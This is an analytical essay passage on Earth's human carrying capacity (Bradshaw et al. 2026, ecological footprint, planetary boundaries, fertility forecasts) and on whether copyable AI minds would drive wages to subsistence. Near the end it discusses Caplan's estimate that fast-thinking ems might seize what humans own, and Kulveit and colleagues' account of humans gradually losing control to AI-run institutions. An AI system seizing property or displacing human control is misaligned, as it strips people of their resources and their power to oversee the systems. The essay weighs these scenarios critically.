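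In 2004 the economists Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld tried to combine the estimates statistically in *Reconsidering the Limits to World Population*. The median of the 94 they used was 7.7 billion, and the range with current technology was 0.65 billion to 98 billion. They concluded that the population expected for 2050 exceeded several of their combined estimates. The world passed 7.7 billion in 2019 without reaching any apparent limit. This is not very surprising, because the 94 estimates answered different questions, so their median does not estimate any one limit.

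Cohen calls human carrying capacity a misleading metaphor borrowed from the management of deer and cattle, which do not choose what to eat or how to produce it. He does not think the population could grow forever. Rockefeller University's *How Many People Can The Earth Support?* quotes his example that not enough rain falls for ordinary farming to feed 694 billion people.

The environmental writer Ted Nordhaus went further in the Erraticus essay and treated the 7 billion limit as the latest version of an old mistake. Genetic Literacy Project's *Earth’s carrying capacity and why the status quo ‘could be collectively suicidal’* (2018), a reply to him, accepts that the capacity is not fixed but argues that people are now reducing it by using up resources that later generations will need. Both could be right, since better seeds raise the capacity while eroded soil and a hotter climate lower it.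 A single estimate of the capacity does not show which effect is larger.

### The line that ends at 12 billion

Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity*, tried to avoid all these choices by using population figures alone. The lead author, Corey Bradshaw, is an ecologist at Flinders University in Australia. *Environmental Research Letters* accepted the paper on 13 March 2026, the day that Ehrlich, one of its eight authors, died. (His earlier forecast of mass famine in the 1970s had failed.)

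One study plotted the growth rate of the world's population against its size for each year from 1800 to 2023. The points fall into three periods.

| Years | Population (billions) | What happened to the yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1949 | 1.0 to 2.5 | Rose by about 0.4 percentage points for each extra billion people |
| 1950–1961 | 2.5 to 3.1 | No clear relationship |
| 1962–2023 | 3.1 to 8.1 | Fell by about 0.24 percentage points for each extra billion people |

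The rise before 1950 is the pattern that von Foerster and Kremer built on, in which more people bring faster growth. Bradshaw and his colleagues call it facilitation. For the years since 1962 they fitted the Ricker model, a version of the logistic equation in which the growth rate falls in a straight line as the population rises. The model's carrying capacity is the population at which the growth rate reaches zero.

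Two data points roughly reproduce the result. The population grew by about 2.2% a year at 3.1 billion people and by about 0.9% at 8.1 billion. The growth rate therefore fell by 1.3 percentage points over 5 billion people, or 0.26 points per billion. At that pace, growth would reach zero after another 3.5 billion people, at 11.6 billion. The fit to all the years gives 11.7 to 12.4 billion.

The line accounts for 95% of the variation in the growth rate since 1962. But a falling growth rate does not have to lead to a ceiling. Growth of 2.2% on 3.1 billion people is about 70 million extra people a year, and so is growth of 0.9% on 8.1 billion. A population that added 70 million people every year would match both figures and keep growing forever. The actual yearly increase rose to about 90 million and has since fallen, which fits a curve with a ceiling better but doesn't show that the environment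 sets the ceiling.

Bradshaw and his colleagues expect the population to reach its maximum between 2067 and 2076 if it keeps to the line. These dates do not follow from their model, in which growth slows as the population nears the ceiling, so the population never quite reaches it. With a ceiling of 12 billion, the line gives about 10.7 billion in the early 2070s and does not pass 11.5 billion until after 2100. To reach the maximum by their dates, the population would have to grow by a steady 0.8% a year, roughly today's rate, instead of slowing as the model predicts.

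### Where 2.5 billion comes from

Bradshaw and his colleagues do not think the Earth could sustain 12 billion people, because they believe people are already living off stocks of fossil fuel and other resources that will run down. To estimate a sustainable population, they looked for the population at which growth was fastest between 1800 and 1949. They report that growth peaked at 1.1% a year in 1929–30, and they put the sustainable population at about 2.47 billion.

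The figures do not match, because about 2 billion people were alive in 1930 and the world reached 2.47 billion only at the end of the 1940s, when the study period ends. Growth then sped up to more than 2% a year by 1962. If the period had run until growth peaked, the same method would have given just over 3 billion. The estimated sustainable population is therefore roughly the number of people who happened to be alive when the first phase ended.

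In the abstract, they attribute the 2.5 billion to the same model fitted to the earlier period. But the line for that period slopes upwards, so it never falls to zero and has no maximum. They also define carrying capacity as the population at which growth approaches zero, but then use the population at which growth was fastest. They give no argument that the Earth can sustain a population of that size.

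They check the number in two ways. An earlier estimate of how many people could live in economic comfort was 3.3 billion, which they call "remarkably close", though it is a third higher. An estimate based on the ecological footprint is 2.35 billion.

### The ecological footprint

The ecological footprint is the area of productive land and water that people need to supply what they consume and to absorb their waste. Mathis Wackernagel, a co-author of the 2026 paper, developed the measure in the 1990s with the ecologist William Rees. Its users compare it with biocapacity, the Earth's area of cropland, pasture, forest, fishing grounds and built-up land. By their accounts, humanity's footprint has exceeded biocapacity since 1970 and is now about 1.7 Earths. In *Overshoot*, Rees concludes that people are degrading the biophysical basis of their own existence.

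An ecological footprint can exceed one Earth because people can cut trees faster than they grow back and emit more carbon dioxide than forests and oceans absorb. This is overshoot in the strict sense, because it shrinks the stock of trees and adds to the stock of carbon dioxide in the air.

To turn the footprint into a population estimate, Bradshaw and his colleagues chose a target of half an Earth. If 8 billion people use 1.7 Earths, half an Earth supports 8 × 0.5/1.7, or 2.35 billion, at today's average consumption. The estimate is proportional to the target, so a target of one Earth would double it.

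| Target | Population at today's average consumption |
|---|---|
| Half an Earth | 2.35 billion |
| 0.7 of an Earth | 3.3 billion |
| One whole Earth | 4.7 billion |
| One whole Earth, if nobody emitted carbon dioxide | about 12 billion |

The last row follows because roughly 60% of the footprint is the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide emissions. Without those emissions, 8 billion people would use about 0.7 of an Earth. Linus Blomqvist and colleagues objected in 2013 that the overshoot in the accounts therefore comes almost entirely from carbon, and this seems right. Carbon dioxide is a very serious problem, but people could solve it with different power stations. By this measure, the Earth could then support five times the population that Bradshaw and his colleagues call sustainable.

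The footprint can also understate overuse. It counts cropland as used at exactly the rate it produces, so it leaves out the damage from farming that wears out the soil. A footprint of one Earth could therefore still be unsustainable.

A target of half an Earth is defensible if one wants to leave room for wild species, but choosing it is a judgement about what people owe to other species. Two estimates do not confirm each other if they agree only after someone has picked the target.

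### Haubrock's comment and the reply

In July 2026 the same journal published a comment by the biologist Phillip Haubrock. His main objection was that growth slowed after 1960 because of the demographic transition, as families chose to have fewer children, so the downward line is not evidence that humanity has hit an ecological limit. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’*, addressed seven objections and accused Haubrock of attacking positions they did not hold.

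They answered that the demographic transition describes what happened without explaining it. Fertility does not simply follow income. In the Indian state of Kerala, where incomes were modest, fertility had fallen to 1.8 births per woman by 1991 because of schooling, public health services and the position of women. Saudi Arabia was far richer but averaged 5.8 between 1980 and 2000. They added that a limit can work without famine, since crowding, conflict or the cost of raising children can lead people to have fewer children.

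The examples refute the idea that higher incomes alone bring births down, but they also support Haubrock. Kerala's births fell for social reasons, without any need for shortages. Saudi Arabia, a desert with very little farmland, had some of the world's larger families.

The wider slowdown in population growth also looks like a social change. Bradshaw and his colleagues found that life expectancy rose throughout the slowdown. Growth slowed first in the richer regions and last in sub-Saharan Africa, in about 2010. If shortage were the cause, one would expect growth to slow first in the poorest places. Among the places they examined, growth fell most steeply in China, where the government limited births by force.

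Their regional ceilings are hard to interpret as measures of how many people the land can support. The maximum for sub-Saharan Africa is 3.2 to 5.2 billion, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 billion for Europe and North America together. The African figure is high because births there have only recently begun to fall, and it is based on about 13 years of data.

If any influence on family size counts as a limit, including people's perceptions, then every fall in births confirms the theory and no observation could count against it. Bradshaw and his colleagues are right that demographic transition theory does not predict such a straight line for sixty years, and it is fair for them to ask what explains it. But the doomsday equation also fitted the past well, and its fit did not show what was causing the growth.

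In their reply, they agreed that a "sustainable" carrying capacity depends on judgements about acceptable consumption, fairness and risk. They also agreed that two quantities which both rise over time, such as population and temperature, can appear related when they are not, and said they had offered those correlations only as supporting evidence. They denied having argued that "r declines therefore carrying capacity is exceeded", where r is the growth rate. That leaves the claim in the paper's title dependent on the footprint, which had supported the same conclusion for decades before anyone drew the line. The data do support the title of an earlier version, *Global human population ended self-facilitation in the 1950s* (Bradshaw 2024).

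Haubrock's comment does not address the environmental damage, but it shows that a slowing growth rate is poor evidence of a limit. The reply shows that the slowdown was real, lasting and nearly worldwide.

### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 Johan Rockström, then head of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and colleagues proposed a way to measure environmental danger without counting people. They listed nine processes that keep the planet in the state it has been in since the last ice age, including climate, the variety of species, the ozone layer, fresh water, and flows of nitrogen and phosphorus from farms. For each process they could measure, they set a boundary at the cautious end of the range where they thought the risk of large or irreversible change begins to rise.

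The climate boundary is 350 parts of carbon dioxide per million parts of air, with a range of uncertainty up to 450. The concentration passed 350 in the late 1980s and is now above 420. That is within the range of rising risk, but it does not show that any natural system has failed.

| Assessment | Boundaries crossed, out of nine |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 3 |
| 2015 | 4 |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2025 | 7 |

Ocean acidification was added in 2025 to the list of planetary boundaries that scientists judge to have been crossed. The list has grown partly because measurement has improved. In 2009 scientists could not yet quantify some of the nine boundaries, such as the one for synthetic chemicals and plastics. But most of the measured pressures have also grown.

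To convert a planetary boundary into a carrying capacity, a forecaster has to divide the limit on total environmental pressure by the pressure each person exerts, which technology can change enormously. In the 1980s, gases from refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer has since begun to recover, although the world has gained more than three billion people. A calculation in 1987 of how many people the ozone layer could support would have been useless, because each person's emissions of those gases then fell so far.

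This argument is weaker for species and farmland. Chemists found cheap replacements for the gases in refrigerators, but eight billion people have to eat, and farming takes land from wild species whatever the technology. Undark's *Ted Nordhaus Is Wrong* cites Liebig's law, the ecological principle that the scarcest necessary resource limits growth, however plentiful the others are. If better technology cannot keep humanity within one of the planetary boundaries, that boundary matters more than the average of all nine.

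### From overshoot to catastrophe

A footprint above one Earth or a crossed boundary does not imply any particular number of deaths, and Bradshaw and his colleagues did not claim that it does. Despite its title, Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* reports that the researchers do not predict a sudden collapse. They expect worse climate impacts, fewer species, less secure food and water, and wider inequality.

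Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and ten colleagues, including Rockström, examined the worst outcomes of climate change in "Climate Endgame" (2022). They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and "decimation" as the loss of a tenth. They did not estimate how likely either was. They complained that hardly anyone had studied the question, and proposed a research programme on how warming might cause mass deaths, directly or by setting off wars, financial crises and failed harvests that worsen one another.

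About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Kemp and his colleagues' best-known estimate is that this number will rise to around two billion by 2070 in a high-emissions scenario. Many of these people would move or buy air conditioning, so the estimate is not a forecast of deaths. The scenario also assumes very fast population growth, towards 12 billion or more by 2100, which looks less likely every year. Matthew Burgess and two colleagues replied that climate researchers had if anything written too much about extreme emissions scenarios. That is a fair point about emissions, but it does not address Kemp's point about consequences, because the climate could prove more sensitive than expected and few people have studied how societies would cope.

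In 2025, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body for specialists who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, published "Planetary Solvency" with scientists at the University of Exeter. They warned that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090. At the extreme end of their severity scale, warming of 3°C or more by 2050 goes with more than four billion deaths.

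These figures have little basis. Four billion is half the world's population, and two billion, the threshold for the next level down, is a quarter. They are thresholds that define the categories, much like Kemp's, and did not come from a model of harvests or disease. The loss of half the world's output seems to go back to a 2023 paper in which some of the same people assumed a temperature that would destroy the whole economy and drew a smooth curve back from it to the present. Actuaries call this a reverse stress test. It is a sensible way to ask what would ruin an insurer, but the result depends on the ruin assumed at the start.

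The four billion deaths depend on warming of 3°C by 2050, which is also improbable. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C, and it would have to warm more than twice as fast as it has lately to reach 3°C by then. The actuaries' criticism of the economic models that governments and pension funds had been using is better supported. Some of those models put the cost of 3°C at a few per cent of output, partly because they left out tipping points, migration and conflict. An estimate that omits the worst outcomes can't show that they are unlikely. Nobody has a well-founded probability that environmental damage will kill a tenth of humanity this century, and the range of reasonable estimates seems to be wide.

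### The opposite fear

The world may not reach the population feared in these estimates. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million fewer than it projected for 2100 a decade earlier. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% ten years before. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) still gave the 10.3 billion peak as the current UN forecast in July 2026.

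The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect the peak much sooner, at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) ("New study: global fertility may fall below replacement for the first time in 2026, bringing the population peak forward to 2056"). They estimate that world fertility has fallen to about 2.2 births per woman or lower, around the level at which a generation replaces itself. In data for more than 200 countries and territories, they found no clear case where the long fall had ended. Dougan's *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026) cites an intermediate forecast in *The Lancet* and lists reductions in the UN's own figures.

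| Forecast | Population at the peak, or in 2100 if still growing | Date of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2015 | 11.2 billion | After 2100 |
| UN, 2019 | 10.9 billion | About 2100 |
| UN, 2024 | 10.3 billion | Mid-2080s |
| *The Lancet*, 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and co-author, 2026 | 9 billion | 2056 |

Population growth will soon test the line that Bradshaw and his colleagues drew. The line implies that the population will be growing by about 0.7% a year when it reaches 9 billion, probably in the late 2030s if the UN is right. If Fernández-Villaverde is right, growth at that size will be zero. Births are already falling, which supports his forecast. According to Dougan, they fell from a record 146 million in 2012 to 132 million in 2025.

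In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso of the University of Texas at Austin argue that a shrinking population is itself a danger, in part because nothing stops the decline at a comfortable level. If women have 1.5 children on average, each generation is about 71% as large as the last. At that rate, a population of 10 billion would fall to about 350 million in ten generations, or about 300 years.

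In *After the Spike*, Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that a shrinking world population would be bad, mainly because people benefit from one another's existence. More people produce more ideas, as in Kremer's model, and share the fixed cost of a vaccine or a railway. They also think a later decline can do little to help the climate, because the number of people will barely change in the decades when emissions have to fall. They want the population to level off, by making it easier to be a parent, and they oppose compulsion.

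Their point about the climate seems correct, and it makes depopulation look less urgent. Even on the earliest forecast, the world will have more people in 2056 than it does today. Slower innovation is a real drawback if ideas depend on how many people are working on them, but research also depends on how many people get an education, and billions still have little. A country's age structure will cause trouble well before its population size does, because fewer workers will have to support more pensioners.

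Dougan takes the argument to its extreme, calling extinction the only plausible outcome. Assuming that fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman, he calculates a population of 10 million in about 2550 and fewer than 10,000 soon after the year 3000. He holds the birth rate constant for a thousand years, a mistake that resembles the one Birchenall made on purpose with Japan. Over that long, even small groups with large families would affect the total. The Amish in the United States number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would reach 10 billion in about three centuries, a projection as absurd as Dougan's.

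Forecasters have been wrong about depopulation before. Fertility in England and Wales fell to 1.7 births per woman in 1933, and the demographer Enid Charles calculated that the population could shrink to a small fraction of its size within a century. Fertility then rose, reaching 2.9 in 1964, and about 60 million people live there now. Spears and Geruso reasonably answer that since 1950 no country where women's average lifetime births have fallen well below two has climbed back to replacement. The baby boom also came before the contraceptive pill was in wide use, when nearly everyone married young.

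## The Malthusian argument about copyable artificial minds

Malthus's argument fails in rich countries partly because people who can afford more children choose to have fewer. That choice doesn't limit the number of software workers, because an owner can keep copying one as long as each new copy pays for itself. Since the 1990s a few economists and philosophers have argued that such copying would bring back the Malthusian trap, both for the artificial minds and for the people who have to compete with them.

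### Copying until the wage reaches the running cost

Suppose a program can do any job a person can do, and running one copy costs $2 an hour, including electricity and computer rental. (These numbers are invented.) If employers pay $30 an hour for the work, whoever runs a copy makes a profit of $28 an hour, so people have a reason to run more copies. As the copies compete for work, the wage falls, and adding more stops being worthwhile only when the wage reaches $2. That is the subsistence wage for an artificial worker, because it just covers the cost of running a copy.

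A person who does the same work can't charge more than a copy does. If r is the cost of running a copy for an hour, and e is the number of hours a person needs to match an hour of its work, employers will pay people at most

w = r / e

If the copy works four times as fast as a person, people earn at most 50 cents an hour. A person who works eight hours a day and needs $10 a day to live has to earn at least $1.25 an hour, so they could not survive on wages alone.

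| Cost of running a copy for an hour | Hours of human work it replaces | Highest human wage per hour | Can a person live on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 4 | $50 | Yes |
| $20 | 4 | $5 | Yes |
| $5 | 4 | $1.25 | Barely |
| $2 | 4 | $0.50 | No |
| $2 | 1 | $2 | Yes |

The argument holds only if the copies can do everything, or nearly everything, that people can do. If they can do only nine tasks in ten, people move into the tenth, where their labor may become scarcer and better paid. Wages could therefore rise for years while machines take over more tasks, then fall quickly when few tasks are left for people.

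### Hanson's uploads

Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, worked out the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagined that engineers learn to scan a brain and run a working model of it on a computer before they learn to design intelligence from scratch. He called such a model an upload. It would have a particular person's memories, skills and wishes, and it could copy itself.

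Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She is willing to make a copy if she thinks its life would be worth living, and the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan out of its wages. She keeps copying herself until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest she would accept. Even if most uploads refuse to copy themselves, a few willing ones are enough to push wages down to the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers are then copies of the same woman.

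Hanson expected selection to favor uploads who are content with little, because they make more copies and lenders seek them out as the most likely to repay. So the population would soon consist mainly of minds that value life "even when life is hard or short". He did not expect them to be as poor as possible, because they would keep rest that made them more productive and lose only comforts that add nothing to output.

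Developers have since built AI systems that do a good deal of skilled work without copying anyone's brain, so Hanson was probably wrong that brain copies would come first. This makes his argument simpler, because a company that owns an AI system can copy it whenever it expects a profit, without the consent that Hanson's lawyer has to give.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described a society of uploads, which he now called ems. He expected wages to fall "to near the full cost of the computer hardware" that runs the ems (quoted by Econlib). He told Gizmodo that a wage would also include a share of the cost of training, divided among all the copies, and any extra needed to get two good ems to compete for the same type of job. If it costs $1 million to train one lawyer and 10,000 copies then work for 5,000 hours each, training adds only two cents an hour. Skilled work would therefore cost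 little more than unskilled work, and firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

### Would such lives be worth living?

Hanson thinks most of them would. Ems would live in virtual surroundings that look luxurious to us, with no hunger, illness or dirt, and nearly all would remember having agreed to the work. He also pointed out that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans until a few centuries ago. In a discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, reading-group notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he insisted that being poor is not like being a slave.

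The economist Bryan Caplan objected in a 2016 debate with Hanson on Econlib, asking whether American parents would feel better about their child's poverty if told that nearly every animal that ever lived had shared it. He also doubted that employers would treat ems kindly, since an em that can't quit is at its employer's mercy, and noted that Stalin's nuclear scientists did excellent work in fear of their lives. Hanson replied that threats work best for routine labour, and that nobody would get more out of the world's most productive people by torturing them.

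Caplan seems right that history gives no reason for optimism here. Whether ems would suffer depends mostly on whether they could refuse work, which is a legal question that Hanson's economics doesn't settle. Even if they could, Hanson's optimism depends on the view that a great many poor lives are better than a few rich ones, which many people reject.

Whether poverty would be bad for AI systems that are not copies of people depends first on whether they feel anything. If they don't, their poverty is not a misfortune for them, and the argument matters only because of what happens to humans.

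### Competition that removes what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that the last two centuries have not refuted Malthus, because people have grown richer only while two unusual conditions held. Human beings reproduce slowly, and they don't much want to maximise their number of descendants. If men did, he noted, they would queue up at sperm banks. Software could remove both conditions. Bostrom thought a population of uploads might double in days. Even if it doubled only once a month, a thousand copies would outnumber humanity in under two years.

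Bostrom also considered outcomes worse than subsistence. Competition would favour whatever works hardest, so love, games, art and conversation would survive only if they were economically useful. In his "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds do nothing but drudgery. In another, uploads hire specialised modules for one mental task after another, until the economy is full of clever processes and nobody is conscious. Neither scenario involves famine or war, and the economy may be booming, but both would be existential catastrophes because humanity would permanently lose most of what it could have had.

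Scott Alexander made much the same case to a wider public in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He used Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a symbol of competition that nobody wants and nobody can stop. He imagined rats that settle on an empty island and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, the rats that give up art have more time to look for food, and after some generations no artists remain. Alexander thought a few things had so far protected people from this fate: spare resources, the limits of the human body, markets and governments that have to please people, and the ability to make and enforce agreements. He argued that technology could weaken each of them, and that copyable minds would use up the spare resources fastest.

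*Moloch and multi-level selection* summarises a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who says that real competition is never perfect, that conditions change too often for anything to settle at a grim optimum, and that the worst Malthusian outcomes have not occurred. The last point is weak against Alexander, who agrees that they haven't but gives reasons why they might. The point about imperfect competition is stronger. If Clark is right, most people lived at subsistence for thousands of years, yet they produced Homer, Gothic cathedrals and a great deal of folk music. Poverty evidently doesn't eliminate everything unnecessary for survival, at least not as fast as human populations change. Nobody knows whether it would do so among minds that copy themselves in minutes.

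### Scarce land and energy

Human wages might fall even without selection among minds. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reached a similar worry through ordinary economics in "Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment" (2017), where they discussed how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny". Machines and people need some of the same things, such as land and energy. As machines multiply, their owners bid up the price of these things, so people face more expensive food and housing while their wages fall. Korinek and Stiglitz also saw a partial solution, because the higher prices enrich whoever owns the scarce resource. A government can tax that income without reducing the supply when the resource is fixed, as land is.

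Matthew Barnett set out the most explicit version in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. His model adds machines to the medieval wage equation, so output per worker falls if companies multiply both workers and machines on a fixed amount of land.

In Malthus's model, the wage can't stay below subsistence for long, because the population then shrinks. Barnett argues that AGI removes this floor. The cheapest worker sets the wage, and if that worker is a program that runs on less energy than a human body, the wage can stay below human subsistence forever.

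How much copying this takes depends enormously on α, the share of production that depends on fixed inputs. The table uses the earlier wage equation to show how much the workforce, counting both people and copies, must grow to lower the wage from $30 an hour to $1.25 if technology doesn't improve.

| α | Growth in the workforce needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5, as on a medieval farm | 576-fold |
| 0.3 | about 40,000-fold |
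| 0.1 | about 63 trillion-fold |

About 3.6 billion people now work. Multiplying that by 40,000 gives 144 trillion workers, and if each ran on 20 watts, like a human brain, they would use about 150 times as much energy as the world does now. The workers in the last row would need about 26 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So if land and energy stay at a tenth of production, wages could not fall to this kind of Malthusian level on Earth. But that share would rise if nothing could replace energy as it became scarce, and the wage would then fall much sooner.

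Barnett put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Unlike Malthus's or Ehrlich's forecasts, this one has both a deadline and a probability. His long-run argument is that technology can't improve forever, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is hard to dispute, but it has almost no bearing on the next century. For the next 20 years, he relies on the possibility that AI copies multiply faster than companies can build the factories, railways and power lines they need to work. He admits that faster innovation might outweigh this, and his one-in-three estimate is a guess about which effect will be larger.

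### The escapes that worked before

Malthus was wrong about the future largely because of smaller families, substitution and fast technical progress. Only some of this helps against copies.

A company has no reason to stop at two copies when a third would make money, so copyable minds have no obvious counterpart to falling human fertility. In the comments on Caplan's debate with Hanson, a reader, Bill Woolsey, asked why anyone would want so many ems, since making them isn't a by-product of something pleasant, as having children is. The answer must be that their owners want what they produce. The number of copies therefore depends on customers, though if only a few people had money to spend, the copies would still have plenty to do for those few.

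Human labour is now the costly input that buyers try to avoid paying for, and a cheap program replaces an expensive person just as coal replaced firewood. But copied minds could also work as engineers and find substitutes for scarce land, metals and energy. If machines can supply ingenuity too, Julian Simon's case for cheap resources gets stronger, while the case that people's own work will stay valuable gets weaker.

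Fast growth is the most promising of the three, at least for a while. In the wage equation, the wage grows at the rate

a − αn

where a is the growth rate of productivity and n that of the workforce. Suppose that the number of workers doubles every year, which makes n about 69%, and that copies doing research raise productivity by 10% a year, several times faster than today. If α is 0.1, wages rise by about 3% a year in spite of the flood of new workers. If α is 0.3, they fall by about 11% a year, and the drop from $30 to $1.25 takes 29 years.

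Neither rate can last for long. Expansion into space would only postpone the limit on such growth, though possibly for a long time, because a civilisation that spreads outward at a steady speed gains volume only with the cube of time. In ten times as long, it gains a thousand times as much room, while a population that doubles yearly grows about a thousandfold every ten years.

### Comparative advantage

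Many economists answer that people will always have something to sell. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties gain by trading even if one is better at everything, as long as each specializes in the work where it gives up the least.

Suppose that in an hour a copy can write 10 reports or pack 20 boxes, while a person can write one report or pack 10 boxes. For each box packed, the copy gives up half a report and the person a tenth, so everyone gains if people pack boxes and copies write reports. But if anyone can run another copy for $2 an hour, a copy can pack boxes for 10 cents each, and nobody will pay a person more than that. A person packing 10 boxes an hour then earns $1, which is less than the $1.25 an hour needed to live. Barnett makes this point without the numbers, and he is right. Comparative advantage guarantees that people can find work and that trade is better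 than no trade, but not that people will earn enough to live on.

The objection becomes much stronger if computing power is scarce, as the economics blogger Noah Smith argued in 2024. Chips that run a copy to pack boxes can't be used for something more valuable at the same time. Suppose that the best available use of the chips earns $200 an hour. Then having a copy pack boxes for an hour costs $200 in lost earnings, however cheap the electricity is, and a person who packs half as fast can earn up to $100 an hour.

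*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models a long run in which wages settle at the value of what the computing power needed to replace a worker could otherwise produce. Output also becomes proportional to computing power and labour together, so each extra copy adds as much as the one before and no longer lowers wages. Barnett reaches the opposite conclusion, mainly because he assumes that production always needs something, such as land or energy, that nobody can make more of.

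For now, computing power is scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of the most advanced AI agents at once. Since agents can work around the clock, that is equivalent to roughly 140 to 720 million people working 40 hours a week, or 4% to 20% of the world's workforce. (Efficient open models could run in the billions, but they are less capable.)

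The scarcity may not last. Epoch AI also finds that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of automating a job would fall from $200 an hour to $2 in less than two years. But the figure comes from tests in maths, science and games of skill, and it describes the price of matching an earlier best model, so the cost of automating whole jobs will probably fall more slowly.

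People may also prefer to deal with other people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares workers to horses. Ploughs and carriages made American horses more useful for a long time, and in 1915 there were about 26 million. Then tractors and cars did the work for less, and by the early 1950s about 2 million were left. The number later recovered to almost 10 million because rich people like to ride. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expects something similar for humans, with the wealthy paying well for companions, coaches and personal servants. This could support a lot of good jobs, but only while the wealthy are human and like being served by humans.

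### Living on something other than wages

Even if wages collapse, people might live well on other income. Hanson made this point in 1994, when he advised readers to shift their investments from their own ability to work to shares and property. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) likewise expect full automation to make most people vastly better off while wages fall, perhaps below subsistence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this optimistic forecast, but it is not contradictory. Caplan and Hanson also agreed, on Econlib, that humans would stay well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to subsist.

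Who owns what makes a large difference, however. The poorer half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth. If the world's annual output of about $115 trillion all went to owners in proportion to their wealth, the poorer half would get about $560 each, or $1.50 a day. If automation multiplied output by ten, they would get about $15 a day. On those numbers, everyone could survive after a very large boom, but without one billions would starve unless somebody helped them.

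A rich enough world could cheaply support everyone alive. Paying each person $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, which is roughly a quarter of today's output but less than 3% of an output ten times as large. Bostrom warns that such a scheme must not pay everyone who can be created. A government that guaranteed an income to every upload and let uploads copy themselves freely would go bankrupt however fast the economy grew. *Superintelligence 17* notes that one way around this is to make parents provide for the copies they create. The problem doesn't arise for AI systems that nobody regards as persons.

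Humans could lose their property or find that it buys too little. Bostrom describes a future in which most humans are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", too poor to afford the medicines and machines around them. *Superintelligence 18* calls this unlikely, as long as people own some capital, don't lose most of it to theft or trickery and don't multiply too fast. Caplan worries more about theft. Hanson's ems think so fast that about a hundred generations of them would pass in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation has only half a per cent chance of seizing what humans own, the chance over the year is about 40%. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. The half per cent is arbitrary, but Caplan's reasoning holds for anything that thinks much faster than its owners, because a small risk in each generation can add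 up to a large one within a human year.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that humans could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever rebels. They say economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, emigrate or refuse to shoot. If AI systems did all of this work, people could still vote and choose what to buy, but companies and governments would be under much less pressure to respond.

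The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on human workers have money to lobby for rules that suit them, and a government that collects its taxes from those companies has less reason to resist. Kulveit and his colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which would be an existential catastrophe. Their argument goes well beyond wages, but it matters for redistribution because, although a rich economy could easily afford to keep everyone in comfort, it is unclear why the people who run it would go on doing so.

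States that live on oil offer some evidence for this. Many tax their citizens little and give them little say, and political scientists have long suspected a connection. Norway is the obvious exception, since it became a democracy long before it found oil and still shares the proceeds. Pensioners are another exception, because they have stopped working but still receive a great deal from governments. But pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old, and even Norway needs a human police force. These cases suggest that established institutions can outlast the need that created them, but nobody knows for how long. Kulveit and his colleagues predict the direction of change but not when it will happen, which makes their forecast hard to score.

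### Limiting the copies

A law could slow the growth in the number of artificial minds, much as the demographic transition slowed human population growth. Bostrom argued in 2004 that only a singleton could make such a limit last. A singleton is a single power at the top of the world order with no outside competitors, such as a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code. If only one country restricts its copies or taxes them heavily, countries that don't will outgrow it and eventually push it aside. Hanson opposed a ban for a similar reason. He thought it would only move the copying elsewhere or underground, and preferred a tax on copies, with the proceeds going to people who lose their wages.

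A singleton has its own dangers. *What is a Singleton?*, also by Bostrom, mentions the burden of another layer of bureaucracy and the risk of war if one nation tries to create a singleton by force. A bad singleton would also lack the rivals that normally keep a government's mistakes in check. Anyone who fears that humans will lose their influence should be wary of giving any one body so much power.

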